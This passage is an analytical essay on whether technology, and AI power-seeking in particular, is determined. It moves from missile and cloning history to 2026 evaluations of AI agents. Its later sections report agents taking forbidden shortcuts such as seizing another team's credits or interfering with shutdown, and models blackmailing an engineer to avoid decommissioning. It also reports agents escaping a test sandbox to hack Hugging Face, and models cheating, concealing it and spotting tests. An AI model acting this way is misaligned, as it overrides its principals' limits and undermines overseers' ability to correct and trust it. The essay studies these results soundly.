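The Navy's behaviour is good evidence against the idea that an organisation will automatically pursue any capability that would make it more powerful. For years the Navy could have worked harder on accuracy but chose other priorities. Technical limits also contributed to the delay, because finding a submarine's position precisely was hard, and some of the improvement had to wait for better instruments and better maps of the Earth's gravity.

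A determinist can also point out that the United States always had an organisation that wanted counterforce. The Air Force sought it from the start, and the Navy did too within about thirty years. The Soviet Union also sought it. Counterforce capability has since kept improving by means other than accuracy. *Burst Height Compensating Super Fuze* (Postol 2017) describes a device that lets a submarine-launched warhead explode above its target when it would otherwise overshoot. This makes the warhead much more likely to destroy a silo without making the missile more accurate. Accuracy may therefore have been one of several forms that counterforce could take.

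The case shows that the Navy might not have sought the capability, or might have sought it at a different time. For the country as a whole, it shows mainly that the capability could have grown at a different speed and by a different route.

The services also wanted power of another kind, in the form of larger budgets, more important missions and independence from each other. In a passage that Beauman (2020) quotes in *from Inventing Accuracy*, MacKenzie reports that American war plans in early 1961 aimed no fewer than 170 nuclear weapons at Moscow. A small fraction would have been enough. The rest were there chiefly because the branches of the armed forces didn't want to give up the Soviet capital for a less prestigious target. MacKenzie warns that the story is not well documented and may not be entirely accurate.

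His explanation for the neglect of accuracy therefore relies partly on something like instrumental convergence. The Air Force and the Navy had different strategies, but both needed money and political support to carry them out. The Air Force got these by promising accuracy, and the Navy by promising something the Air Force couldn't offer. Someone who correctly predicted that both services would seek resources could still have been wrong about which weapons they would want. Goal Pursuit is safer as a claim about broad means, such as money, than about any particular capability, because a capability's usefulness depends on the agent's plan and on what its rivals already have.

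### Technologies that people held back

The Navy did eventually favor accuracy, so a stronger case for social shaping would be a technology that people could have had but permanently did without. Maas has been surveying such cases for what they might teach about AI, and had found about 160 candidates when he described the project on GreaterWrong. They include technologies that people delayed, declined to develop, or abandoned after developing them. In some cases one actor decided alone, while in others several actors coordinated or outsiders imposed the restraint. Maas also subjectively rates how strong the restraint was in each case and how well the case transfers to advanced AI.

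The number of cases is good evidence that restraint isn't rare, but it doesn't measure how often restraint succeeds, because Maas collected cases of restraint rather than sampling all the technologies that people tried to restrain. He also writes that many of the candidates need much more analysis. Some may turn out to be technologies that didn't work well or that nobody could afford. Lists of simultaneous inventions have the same selection problem, except that they collect cases that seem to support determinism.

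#### Human cloning

Scientists in Scotland cloned a sheep, Dolly, in 1996, and many countries soon banned the cloning of human babies. In 2018 Chinese scientists announced that they had cloned monkeys with a similar technique. As far as anyone knows, nobody has yet cloned a person. Several laboratories could probably have tried, so it seems contingent whether people seek a capability at all.

Barnett and colleagues seem right that human cloning would take too long to give anyone an advantage. A government that cloned its best physicist would get a baby, who might not grow up to be a physicist. Infertile couples also have other treatments. Few people therefore had a strong reason to defy the ban, and the case is weak evidence about technologies that bring benefits within a year.

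A related case suggests how a ban can hold after somebody breaks it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Scientists around the world condemned him, a Chinese court sent him to prison, and the practice didn't spread. That is a fairly good result for a technology that affects one family at a time, but it would be much less reassuring for one where a single violation could do enormous damage.

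#### Nuclear power

Countries with access to similar reactors have made very different decisions about them. France came to produce most of its electricity from nuclear power. Austria completed a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, but a narrow majority voted against using it in a 1978 referendum, and it was never switched on. Germany built many reactors and closed the last in 2023.

Barnett and colleagues would object that this restraint was easy because substitutes were available. On this view, the case shows that only the choice of energy source was contingent, because Austrians wanted electricity as much as the French did. Germany is a modest test of this objection because the loss of Russian gas in 2022 made the alternatives much more expensive. The government kept its last three reactors running for a few extra months and then closed them anyway. But Germany could still burn coal,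 so it gave up some money and cleaner air but kept its electricity supply.

Nuclear power also arose less naturally than the objection suggests. MacKenzie and Wajcman point out that governments often backed it despite its economic drawbacks because they wanted material for bombs and their own energy supply. If so, commercial usefulness alone didn't produce nuclear power, and some countries' later retreat from it is a poor test of whether people can resist an overwhelmingly useful technology.

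#### Where there is no good substitute

Nuclear weapons, which Barnett and colleagues consider the proper test, spread to several countries, but many more could have built them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but today nine do. Sweden ran a serious programme for years and gave it up in the 1960s. In these cases, whether a state sought the weapons at all was contingent, even though they offered an obvious and immediate military advantage.

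One can extend the objection to some of these cases. West Germany and Japan had American protection, which one could call a substitute for their own bomb. Sweden belonged to no alliance, but its leaders may have expected American help in a war, and its officers worried that a bomb would use up the money for everything else. Like the US Navy with its missiles, they were comparing the weapon with other means to the same end. Nuclear weapons still existed despite this restraint, and several countries could forgo them partly because a friendly power had them.

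South Africa went further and dismantled the six nuclear bombs it had secretly built. It did so around 1990, as Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the threat that had helped to justify the bombs was fading.

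## What the history implies for artificial agents

An advanced AI agent might be able to prevent people from dismantling it, unlike the bombs that South Africa dismantled. This is one reason to doubt that we can learn much about such agents from the history of technology. Another is that many of the historical cases come from societies very unlike our own.

### Which societies count as evidence

A determinist can answer that Cahokia's lack of writing is irrelevant to AI because Cahokia was never going to build a computer, and that we can learn about AI only from industrial societies with competitive markets. Heilbroner gave a reason for this view in the later essay that Maas quotes. He thought capitalism acts as an "economic force field" that guides how people apply technology, so we can say far more about technology's path in nineteenth-century America than in ancient China or Rome. If so,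 economic forces must have a very strong influence on today's AI companies.

Maas calls this kind of dismissal a "no true Scotland" argument. Someone who insists that no Scotsman puts sugar on his porridge can dismiss any Scotsman who does by saying he isn't a true Scotsman. To avoid this, a determinist needs a principled way to pick out the societies that count, and Maas doesn't think there is one. A criterion based on surviving art favours people who built in stone. The Kushans built wooden towers at least 400 feet tall near modern Peshawar in the second century, but lightning fires eventually destroyed them. A criterion based on how well a society treated its people would exclude many oppressive states whose inventions are clearly relevant. Resilience fails too, because some well-equipped states fell to rivals with less technology.

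Maas proposes instead that we admit complex societies of every kind as evidence and decide afterwards how much weight to give each case. He accepts that we can usually learn more from recent societies that resemble ours. But he thinks slow-changing societies have an advantage too, because it is easier to tell what an invention did if the next one didn't arrive for a century.

The rule seems right for questions about what is possible. Cahokia, a medieval city on the Mississippi, refutes the claim that every large hierarchical society must have writing, and would refute it even if it were the only exception. But a forecast that AI companies will build whatever is profitable is about how firms behave under competition, and Cahokia has little bearing on that. Heilbroner's restriction makes more sense for such forecasts. It doesn't guarantee a determinist answer, though, because the gas refrigerator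 and the inaccurate Polaris missile also came from an industrial society with plenty of competition.

People also cite history as reassurance. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) observes that "history offers no examples of true singularities", and that societies have absorbed past upheavals into new institutions. That is true of humanity as a whole but not of every society. The Aztec state, for example, collapsed after Cortés arrived. And even if a break that ended human control were coming, people living before it would find no example in their history.

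### Resistance to machines

In an August 2026 paper, Jedlička uses the history of technology to criticise two scenarios of AI risk. In one, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and job losses accumulate until society collapses. The other, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, is gradual disempowerment.

Neither scenario includes serious opposition, but Jedlička expects some because of earlier revolts. In 1811 and 1812 English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed the machines that threatened their jobs, and in the 1830s farm labourers smashed threshing machines. Jedlička expects AI to provoke resistance too, perhaps from better-organised people, since many of the workers it threatens are highly skilled. Countries would also respond differently. The expectation of advanced AI might even cause enough political upheaval to redirect its development before it arrives,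 which Jedlička calls a "social singularity". A forecast of AI catastrophe could then be self-defeating, unlike Moore's law, which MacKenzie saw as a self-fulfilling forecast.

The evidence that people resisted machines is stronger than the evidence that they succeeded. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the textile industry mechanised anyway. The farm labourers did better, since farmers in parts of southern England were slow to bring threshing machines back. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly over AI and won rules on its use. These cases support Jedlička's view that a smooth slide into disempowerment is unlikely, but they don't show that resistance would prevent disempowerment.

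Rulers in the past also needed people to put down revolts, and those people could change sides, as the soldiers in Petrograd did in February 1917. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that security forces equipped with AI could keep a revolution from succeeding. Jedlička thinks they discuss this too briefly, but the possibility is a reason to expect that the historical pattern won't continue.

Kulveit is also an odd person to accuse of determinism. *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* attacks the Mechanize essay for its "complete technological determinism" and argues that a civilisation that became better at acting intentionally could choose its path through the possible technologies. Describing a slide that nobody stops does not imply that it is unstoppable.

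Jedlička's history matters to the power-seeking argument mainly through Disempowerment, the premise that people fail to correct the problem in time. Jedlička calls the historical analogies heuristic and doesn't rule out that AI systems might attempt a takeover regardless of public debate. The Luddites knew which machines they objected to and where to find them, but people facing an AI system that hid its aims might not know which system to object to or where to find it.

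### A machine that chooses

A bicycle doesn't look for smoother roads, and a guided missile corrects its course but won't try to obtain more fuel or stop Congress from cancelling the programme. The histories of these machines are therefore about the people around them, such as the racers who wanted speed and the admirals who wanted a mission of their own. The instrumental convergence thesis is about the thing people build, so evidence that people could have built a different bicycle can't show what an AI agent would do once it had a goal.

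People disagree about whether AI differs from bicycles in this respect. The historian Yuval Noah Harari said in a television interview that "AI is not a tool, it is an agent" and might take power away from us. Margaryan (2025) replies in *AI is not an agent* that this way of thinking is mistaken and that AI is a tool. For instrumental convergence, the word matters less than whether a system chooses means to an end, and how wide a range it chooses from. A satnav chooses only among routes, so controlling the traffic lights to shorten the journey is not one of its options. A system that can write programs, spend money and send emails has many more means to choose from. Harari and Margaryan could each be right about some systems.

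In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject technological determinism, "especially the notion of AI itself as an agent in determining its ...". But an AI system can be an agent without determining the future of AI. A system that books flights and negotiates refunds chooses how to achieve its goals, while people still decide whether to keep, change or replace it.

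Suppose a company carelessly released a system that took control from people. Technology would then develop regardless of what people wanted, which is roughly what strict determinists believe has always happened. The disaster would have made something like determinism true. But the argument that the disaster could happen doesn't presuppose determinism, since the company could have kept the system in the laboratory.

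### Churches, revolutions and other agents

Bicycles are not agents, so one option is to study the history of agents instead. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay written with extensive help from AI, does this for instrumental convergence. Revolutionaries in France, Russia, China, Cuba and Iran had very different ideals, but all moved quickly to control the army, the police, the press and the schools. The medieval Catholic Church, which wanted to save souls, fought kings over the right to appoint bishops because bishops controlled land and courts.

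These cases are closer to the thesis than any machine is, and they support Goal Realization, the claim that certain means are useful for many goals. They are weaker evidence for Goal Pursuit because the essay collects agents that sought power. Revolutionaries who neglect the army seldom succeed enough to be included. Others had the same final goal but chose different means. In 1084, while the pope and the emperor were fighting over bishops, Bruno of Cologne and six companions founded the Carthusians in an Alpine valley, an order that sought salvation mostly in silence. The essay also cites the US Department of Homeland Security as having accumulated powers over immigration and disaster relief, but this is a poor example because Congress gave the department those jobs when it created it.

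All these agents were also humans or groups of humans. How much this matters depends on how much AI systems resemble people. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* observes that the most advanced systems seem much more human than the single-minded optimisers of the classic arguments. If they resemble us because they learn from what we write, human history becomes better evidence about them. But we would then have to expect some AI systems to resemble the Carthusians, as well as some that resemble the revolutionaries.

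### What developers pass on

The history of machines bears on one step of the argument, which is how developers decide what goals to train into their systems and how those systems should choose. People in organisations with customers, rivals and budgets make these decisions, as they did decisions about missile accuracy and machine tools. Barnett and colleagues call the choice between building tools and building agents a "false choice" because they think competition will settle it. Since this is a claim about builders, one can check it against what builders have done.

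Jedlička writes that early decisions by developers can leave "foundational imprints" on later models. Some Chinese models refuse politically sensitive questions, as one would expect given China's content rules. Elon Musk has promoted Grok, his company xAI's chatbot, as "anti-woke". Developers may carry such traits into later models by reusing data and training methods. Jedlička compares this with railways in the United States, which had more than twenty incompatible track gauges before the Civil War. The Union's victory helped make one of them the standard.

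A developer can retrain a model more easily than a railway can move its rails, so these imprints may be less permanent. But they show that developers with different interests produce systems that behave differently. Some design choices also seem riskier than others. Narayanan and Kapoor single out the use of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, to optimise a single objective over a long period. The boat that went round in circles collecting points came from training of this kind. Narayanan and Kapoor expect agents built this way to be more useless than dangerous in the real world. If they are right, buyers will reject such agents. But if the agents turn out to be useful, the history of refrigerators and machine tools suggests that a large company's interest in a design can outweigh the design's drawbacks for everyone else.

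The analogy with missiles fails in one important respect, because honesty is harder to measure than accuracy. Engineers could fire a missile and measure how far it landed from the target. Developers can test how often a system tells the truth, but a system that aimed only to pass the tests might get the same score as an honest one. The history of technology is therefore good evidence of what developers will try to make, but much weaker evidence of how often they will succeed, since a technology like the bicycle could not pretend to have the properties its makers wanted.

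### Twenty developers

If twenty developers each run an independent 5% risk of producing a dangerously power-seeking system, the probability of at least one such system is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A historian studying one of these developers might correctly conclude that a decision to test for another month kept its system safe. But without that developer, the overall probability would still have been about 62%. The outcome can therefore be contingent for every developer and still be likely for the industry, which is one way Misa's close observers and broad observers could both be right.

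The likely outcome isn't a determined one, however. A law that cut every developer's risk to 1% would lower the overall probability to 18%.

The calculation depends heavily on developers being independent, but real developers read the same research, train on much of the same data and hire each other's staff. If they all succeeded or all failed together, the probability of at least one dangerous system would stay at 5%, however many developers there were.

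Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on what the 5% represents. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish two kinds of uncertainty, using the asteroid YR4 as an example of the first. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was already either on course to hit or not, and further measurements showed which. The risk of nuclear war is different because it depends on events that haven't happened yet. Narayanan and Kapoor think catastrophic misalignment is like the asteroid, since the true risk may well be zero. If the 5% reflects doubt about whether a method that every developer uses produces power-seeking at all, twenty developers share a single uncertainty, just as twenty observatories watching one asteroid don't make an impact more likely. But if it reflects accidents of training and lapses in testing, each developer adds a separate risk.

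Some of the risk is probably shared and some separate. The middle row of this table assumes a 2.5% chance of a flaw that affects everyone, with separate risks making up the rest of each developer's 5%.

| How the risks are related | At least one developer produces a dangerous system | All twenty do |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64% | Practically 0% |
| Half shared | 42% | 2.5% |
| Entirely shared | 5% | 5% |

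In every row, an average of one developer has a dangerous system. Trouble is therefore less likely when developers are more similar, but much worse if it happens.

The calculation also assumes that all the developers are equally careful. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly where mistakes are costly, partly because hospitals and similar institutions are cautious. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that Narayanan and Kapoor are looking at the most conservative users, while the most aggressive ones will set the pace. Safety could likewise depend mostly on the least careful developers. If the risks are independent, nineteen developers with a 1% risk each have a combined risk of 17%. Adding a twentieth with a 50% risk raises it to 59%.

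Even one dangerous system would not necessarily cause a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine telling a robot to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. They also want defences outside the AI system, such as better-protected infrastructure. If such measures stopped nine in ten dangerous systems, and the risks were independent, the probability that at least one got through would be about 10% instead of 64%. Carlsmith, who takes the danger more seriously than they do, also puts less weight than some other writers on scenarios in which a single actor comes to dominate the world.

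But the robot gets caught because it misbehaves when little is at stake. A system that understood it was being tested would pay for the paperclips and pass. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to help detect it. Using other systems is more reassuring if flaws arise independently, because most of those systems will then be sound. If every developer's systems have the same flaw, the systems used as checkers will have it too.

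## How much power-seeking varies among present AI systems

If systems from different developers share a tendency to seek power, they should behave alike when researchers give them the same opportunity. Several groups tested this in 2026 by measuring propensity, meaning how often a system does something when it could do otherwise, not capability.

If power-seeking comes from the structure of a situation, agents should seek power more often when it is more useful, whoever built them. If it comes from how people build and train the agents, it should vary between developers and change with training. Both can be true, just as drivers speed more when they are late, but some never speed. The most informative experiments therefore vary both the usefulness of power and the system being tested.

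### Ten models and a forbidden shortcut

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave AI agents seven computing jobs of the kind an office might hand to a remote assistant. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, a cloud service was about to slow down because its budget had run short. The agent could scale the service and request more money, or it could take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In other jobs, the shortcut was to use an account with more privileges or to interfere with a planned shutdown. The prompt didn't mention the shortcut, but the agent could discover it from the available files and tools.

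Each job came in eight versions. Ten models attempted every version of every job three times, which makes 210 runs per version and 1,680 in total.

| Rule about the shortcut | Other conditions | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | None (the baseline) | 4 |
| Forbidden | Somebody is watching | 6 |
| Forbidden | Success is critical | 4 |
| Forbidden | Success is critical, with existential stakes | 3 |
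| Vague | None | 14 |
| Permitted | None | 17 |
| Permitted | The shortcut doesn't help | 1 |
| Forbidden | The official route doesn't work | 37 |

The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, because the shortcut was then the only way to finish. In the two versions that permitted the shortcut, agents used it 17 times when it helped and once when it didn't, a difference of 7.6 points. An agent that took shortcuts out of habit would have taken the useless one as well, so usefulness does raise the rate, as the structural view predicts. Telling the agents that success was critical had no effect.

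But the models differed about as much as the versions did. Two Google models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced 57 of the 86 cases (66.3%). Their combined rate was 17.0%, about eight times the 2.2% rate of the other eight models. Blocking the official route multiplied the baseline rate by about nine. The size of the gap between the Gemini models and the rest is uncertain, with resampling of the jobs and models giving a range of about 3 to 28 percentage points.

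Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut, even in the 21 runs each had with the official route blocked. In one such run of the budget job, another model, GLM-5.1, took 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. The sample is small, and a model that took the shortcut one time in ten would still have an 11% chance of never taking it in 21 runs. Even so, these two models behaved much as Thorstad does when he declines to rob a bank, passing up a shortcut that would have helped because something else counted for more.

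Usefulness also didn't predict which jobs would produce the most cases. All seven jobs had a useful shortcut, but three of them accounted for 73 of the 86 cases. The overall rate includes 18 runs in which the rules allowed the shortcut. When the rules clearly forbade the shortcut and the official route worked, agents took the shortcut in 17 of 840 runs, or 2.0%.

A smaller follow-up tested the two Gemini models on the three worst jobs. When the official route didn't work, the agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them of the policy cut this to 4 of 18, and so did giving them an approved way to report the obstacle. An employer could therefore prevent many of these shortcuts without retraining the model, at least for these jobs.

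All of this concerns means that help with a single job, whereas the instrumental convergence thesis is about means that help with nearly any final goal. An agent that takes credits because its job requires 500 more of them differs from Omohundro's chess robot, which gathers resources for games it hasn't started. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues accept that their results alone don't confirm the thesis, and they found no evidence of coherent planning against the users.

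### Threats, difficulty and consequences

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested for power-seeking that a job didn't require. Seven models each administered a Linux computer under four conditions, with ten runs per condition and ten jobs per run, for a total of 2,800 jobs. An AI judge flagged actions that went beyond the job, such as an agent giving itself extra permissions.

The judge flagged 51 jobs (1.82%). Human reviewers confirmed 40 of them, and the corrected rates ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. That model accounts for over half the total, but Azarm and colleagues think part of its score reflects confusion rather than power-seeking. The agents could see the names of later jobs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes started the next one without instructions, guessing what it involved.

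To check that the judge could recognise power-seeking, they also explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire privileges and to persist despite termination signals. The judge flagged all 40 runs, so the test detects blatant cases, but it may miss subtle ones. The judge was also Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the reviewers checked only a sample of the jobs it passed.

In two of the four conditions, the researchers warned the agents that they would be terminated if they passed fewer than 70% of the tests. An agent that reasoned like the chess robot should have sought more power under this threat. The judge's rate was 2.00% with no warning, 1.00% with the threat alone, 2.14% with a notice that someone would review the work, and 2.14% with both. The threat had no clear effect on power-seeking overall, but it changed how some models behaved. Claude Opus 4.6 often went back to repair jobs it had failed earlier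 and openly gave the 70% threshold as its reason. The researchers call this self-preservation, but it is also behavior an employer might want. A drive to survive isn't necessarily a drive for power over people when good work is the easiest way to survive.

Difficulty mattered more, with a rate of 8.7% for jobs that took an agent 16 to 20 steps and 1.0% for those that took five or fewer. This resembles the effect of blocking the official route, since agents may start looking for other means when the obvious ones fail. Some of the difference arises because a longer job offers more chances to do something wrong. But if every step carried the same small risk, an 18-step job would have only four or five times the rate of a four-step job, and the observed difference was nearly ninefold. The pattern was significant within only two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2.

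A lack of persistence may also explain why Grok 4 Fast had the lowest rate of power-seeking. It usually gave up on hard jobs after four or five tries and completed at most 43% of its jobs in any condition, while GPT-5.2 reached 75%. If that is why its rate was low, the rate is not very reassuring, because developers are trying hard to make agents more persistent.

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, draws on over 600,000 samples from 23 models in 11 settings. In one setting, an assistant that sorts a chief executive's messages could suppress a message recommending that the company stop using the assistant. The researchers independently varied twelve features of these settings. Six were strategic, meaning that they should matter to an agent pursuing a goal. These included a threat of replacement and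 a conflict between the AI's goal and what people wanted. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant text, and instructions to act independently or consult people.

If the behaviour were purely strategic, the first six features would provide nearly all of the explanation. They provided slightly more than half, and between 30% and 70% for most models. This share showed no clear trend as models became more capable. Järviniemi and colleagues say it is unclear whether half is a lot. It is at least enough to show that strategy has some influence on these systems, but too little to predict their behaviour from strategy alone.

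More capable models reacted more strongly to conflicts between their goal and people's wishes. This is less ominous than it sounds. In the setting with the largest effect, the models had mostly failed to send an urgent email because they had stopped to ask the user for clarification.

The oddest result from the institute's settings is that it made little difference whether the forbidden action would work. An assistant that hides a message to save itself has no reason to hide it once the decision is final. In *Instrumental Choices*, by contrast, agents almost never took a shortcut that didn't help. One explanation is that those agents could easily tell whether the shortcut would finish the job, while the clues in the institute's settings were often subtle and the models may have missed them. Another is that present models pay much more attention to whether an action completes their current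 task than to what happens to them afterwards. If so, they already choose means to an end but mostly lack the long-term goals that would make survival and resources valuable to them. Neither experiment can show which explanation is right.

### What instructions and training change

A sentence or two in the prompt can have a much larger effect than any of these features. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) gave models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family 76 written scenarios on topics such as avoiding shutdown and copying oneself. Each prompt ended with either a short instruction encouraging the model to protect its ability to finish its objective or one telling it to be transparent and accept being overridden. A second AI model judged the answers. One mid-sized model proposed or endorsed power-seeking in 81.69% of its answers with the first instruction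 and 2.82% with the second.

Hoscilowicz ran no version without an added sentence, and the first addition practically asks for the behaviour, so neither figure is the model's default rate. The models also only wrote about what they would do. But the gap shows that the model has no single rate of power-seeking. In the same model before it was trained to follow instructions, the rate fell only from 60% to about 25%. So the ability to reduce power-seeking with a sentence is itself a product of training. That ability also carries a risk, because anyone else can add the opposite sentence.

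Training can change what a model does without such a reminder. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that, in a fictional test, models from several developers sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The models' written reasoning closely resembled Omohundro's argument. One model wrote that being decommissioned would end its ability to serve its main goal, and that it therefore had to prevent this.

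Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why Anthropic's own models misbehaved. They think the main cause was a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. In their view, when the model acted as an agent with tools, it fell back on what it had learned about AI from the text it was first trained on, which included a good deal of science fiction. One piece of evidence is that Claude misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a different name.

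They then tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of runs on an average of three such tests:

- They trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing very similar temptations. The rate fell only to 15%.
- They used examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons. The rate fell to about 3%.
- They trained it to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas of their own. The rate fell to about 1%, with a small fraction of the training text.

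In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why) and on stories about admirable AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a further test, this kind of improvement survived later reinforcement learning.

Blackmail was just as useful to the AI after this training as before, because the researchers hadn't changed the tests. The fall from 22% to 1% is therefore strong evidence that power-seeking is shaped by training. A defender of instrumental convergence can fairly reply that Omohundro predicted these drives would be present unless explicitly counteracted, and that they were present until Anthropic counteracted them. But if Kutasov and colleagues are right about the cause, the model behaved this way by default partly because its training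 data described AIs that did, and not only because it had inferred that survival was useful.

It is less clear how far the improvement extends. Training on examples close to the tests produced good scores on those tests but no improvement in separate audits. Such training is risky because it hides a problem without solving it. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that Claude found training fixes for ten kinds of failure, but the same caution applies because the improvements were on the benchmarks the fixes targeted. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that one reason for Anthropic to study what happens inside its models is to anticipate how training will shape their alignment.

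What a model learns from an example also depends on what it has read before. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models different documents about how they should behave, then trained them on identical examples. The models could end up with different values depending on the documents. These experiments suggest that the goals an agent takes into new situations aren't drawn at random, contrary to what Krakovna and Kramar assumed, and that developers can influence those goals, but not yet reliably.

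### Predictions that might help to cause what they predict

If models learn how AIs behave from what people write about them, people who predict that AI will seek power may be making power-seeking slightly more likely. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four small language models from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. For two of the models, they added invented documents, about 1% of the text, in which AIs behaved well or badly in high-stakes situations.

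The researchers then described situations to each model and offered it two actions. The worse action would help with many possible goals. For example, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The added documents covered the situations in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

| What the model read | Worse action chosen, first set | Worse action chosen, second set |
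|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a large effect, which carried over to the second set. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. A model guessing between two actions would pick the worse one half the time, so 45% and 51% are both close to guessing. The extra bad examples also made no difference on the second set. Removing discussion of AI did help, which suggests that ordinary writing on the subject has some bad influence.

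The four models then had the same further training, which turns a raw model into an assistant. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose early training included documents about well-behaved AIs chose the worse action 9% of the time, against 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Even the model whose early training included extra documents about badly behaved AIs now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. All these models were far smaller than today's best and only picked answers from a list, and training was too expensive for the researchers to repeat each run.

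Other work suggests that the associations a model has picked up can matter as much as the behaviour it practises. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), Anthropic researchers found that models which learned to cheat on tasks went on to misbehave in other ways, and that the other misbehaviour stopped when documents broke the link between cheating and being bad. The paper also reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, worries the problem may get much worse once models think of themselves as superhuman AIs, because people have written such dark things about such AIs.

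This differs from the self-fulfilling forecast that MacKenzie saw in Moore's law, where engineers read the prediction and worked to make it true. Here the machine learns from the prediction, and nobody has to believe it. The outcome is not inevitable in either case, since different expectations would have led to a different result. A prediction of AI power-seeking that came true this way would therefore be a poor argument for technological determinism.

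The results also don't imply that people should stop writing about the danger. Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI, and many of the good examples describe an AI that considers the harmful option and rejects it. Silence would also have a downside, because Anthropic fixed the blackmail problem after researchers had looked for it and published what they found. And training on text can't fully explain unwanted behaviour, since the AI that steered a boat in circles to collect points was never trained on text.

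### Cheating in newer models

The models in these experiments are no longer the latest. The newest comparison, by the security start-up Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which is not quite the same as seeking power. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store and deleted a large file another team was using. That agent gained no lasting power, but it had the same sort of incentive as the agents that took another team's credits.

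In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the cheating rate at 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal gives 62.8% for Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash. The usefulness of cheating can't easily explain such a wide range, since every model faced the same 25 scenarios. The spread among Google's models also suggests that the rate depends on how a developer trains each model rather than being a fixed trait of the company.

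The best models can do badly on other tests. In July the UK AI Security Institute checked five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked. This result is closer to what the structural view predicts, at least for hard tasks with a tempting shortcut.

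Some agents also caused trouble outside the laboratory. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes how a group of OpenAI agents left a controlled test environment in July and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* describes further unauthorised actions online during a British evaluation.

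Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm "in pursuit of a narrow task". The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, so the incidents don't show what customers' agents would do. But they do show that a hard enough task can lead an agent to seek access nobody gave it, even if it has no grand ambition.

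### What the rates can and can't measure

Low rates might only show that the models recognised a test. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues searched the agents' written reasoning for signs of this and found 11 clear cases in 1,680 runs, and in ten of them the agent didn't take the shortcut. One Gemini model wrote that it would fail an alignment test if it broke the policy. This kind of search misses suspicions that a model doesn't write down, and Lindsey reports that a recent Claude model is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

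This is a particular problem for the reassuring results. Among the models whose reasoning the UK institute could read, the recent Claude models most often said they suspected a test, so their good behaviour there is harder to interpret. The bias can also make models look worse, because a model that takes a melodramatic scenario for fiction may play the villain if the story seems to call for one.

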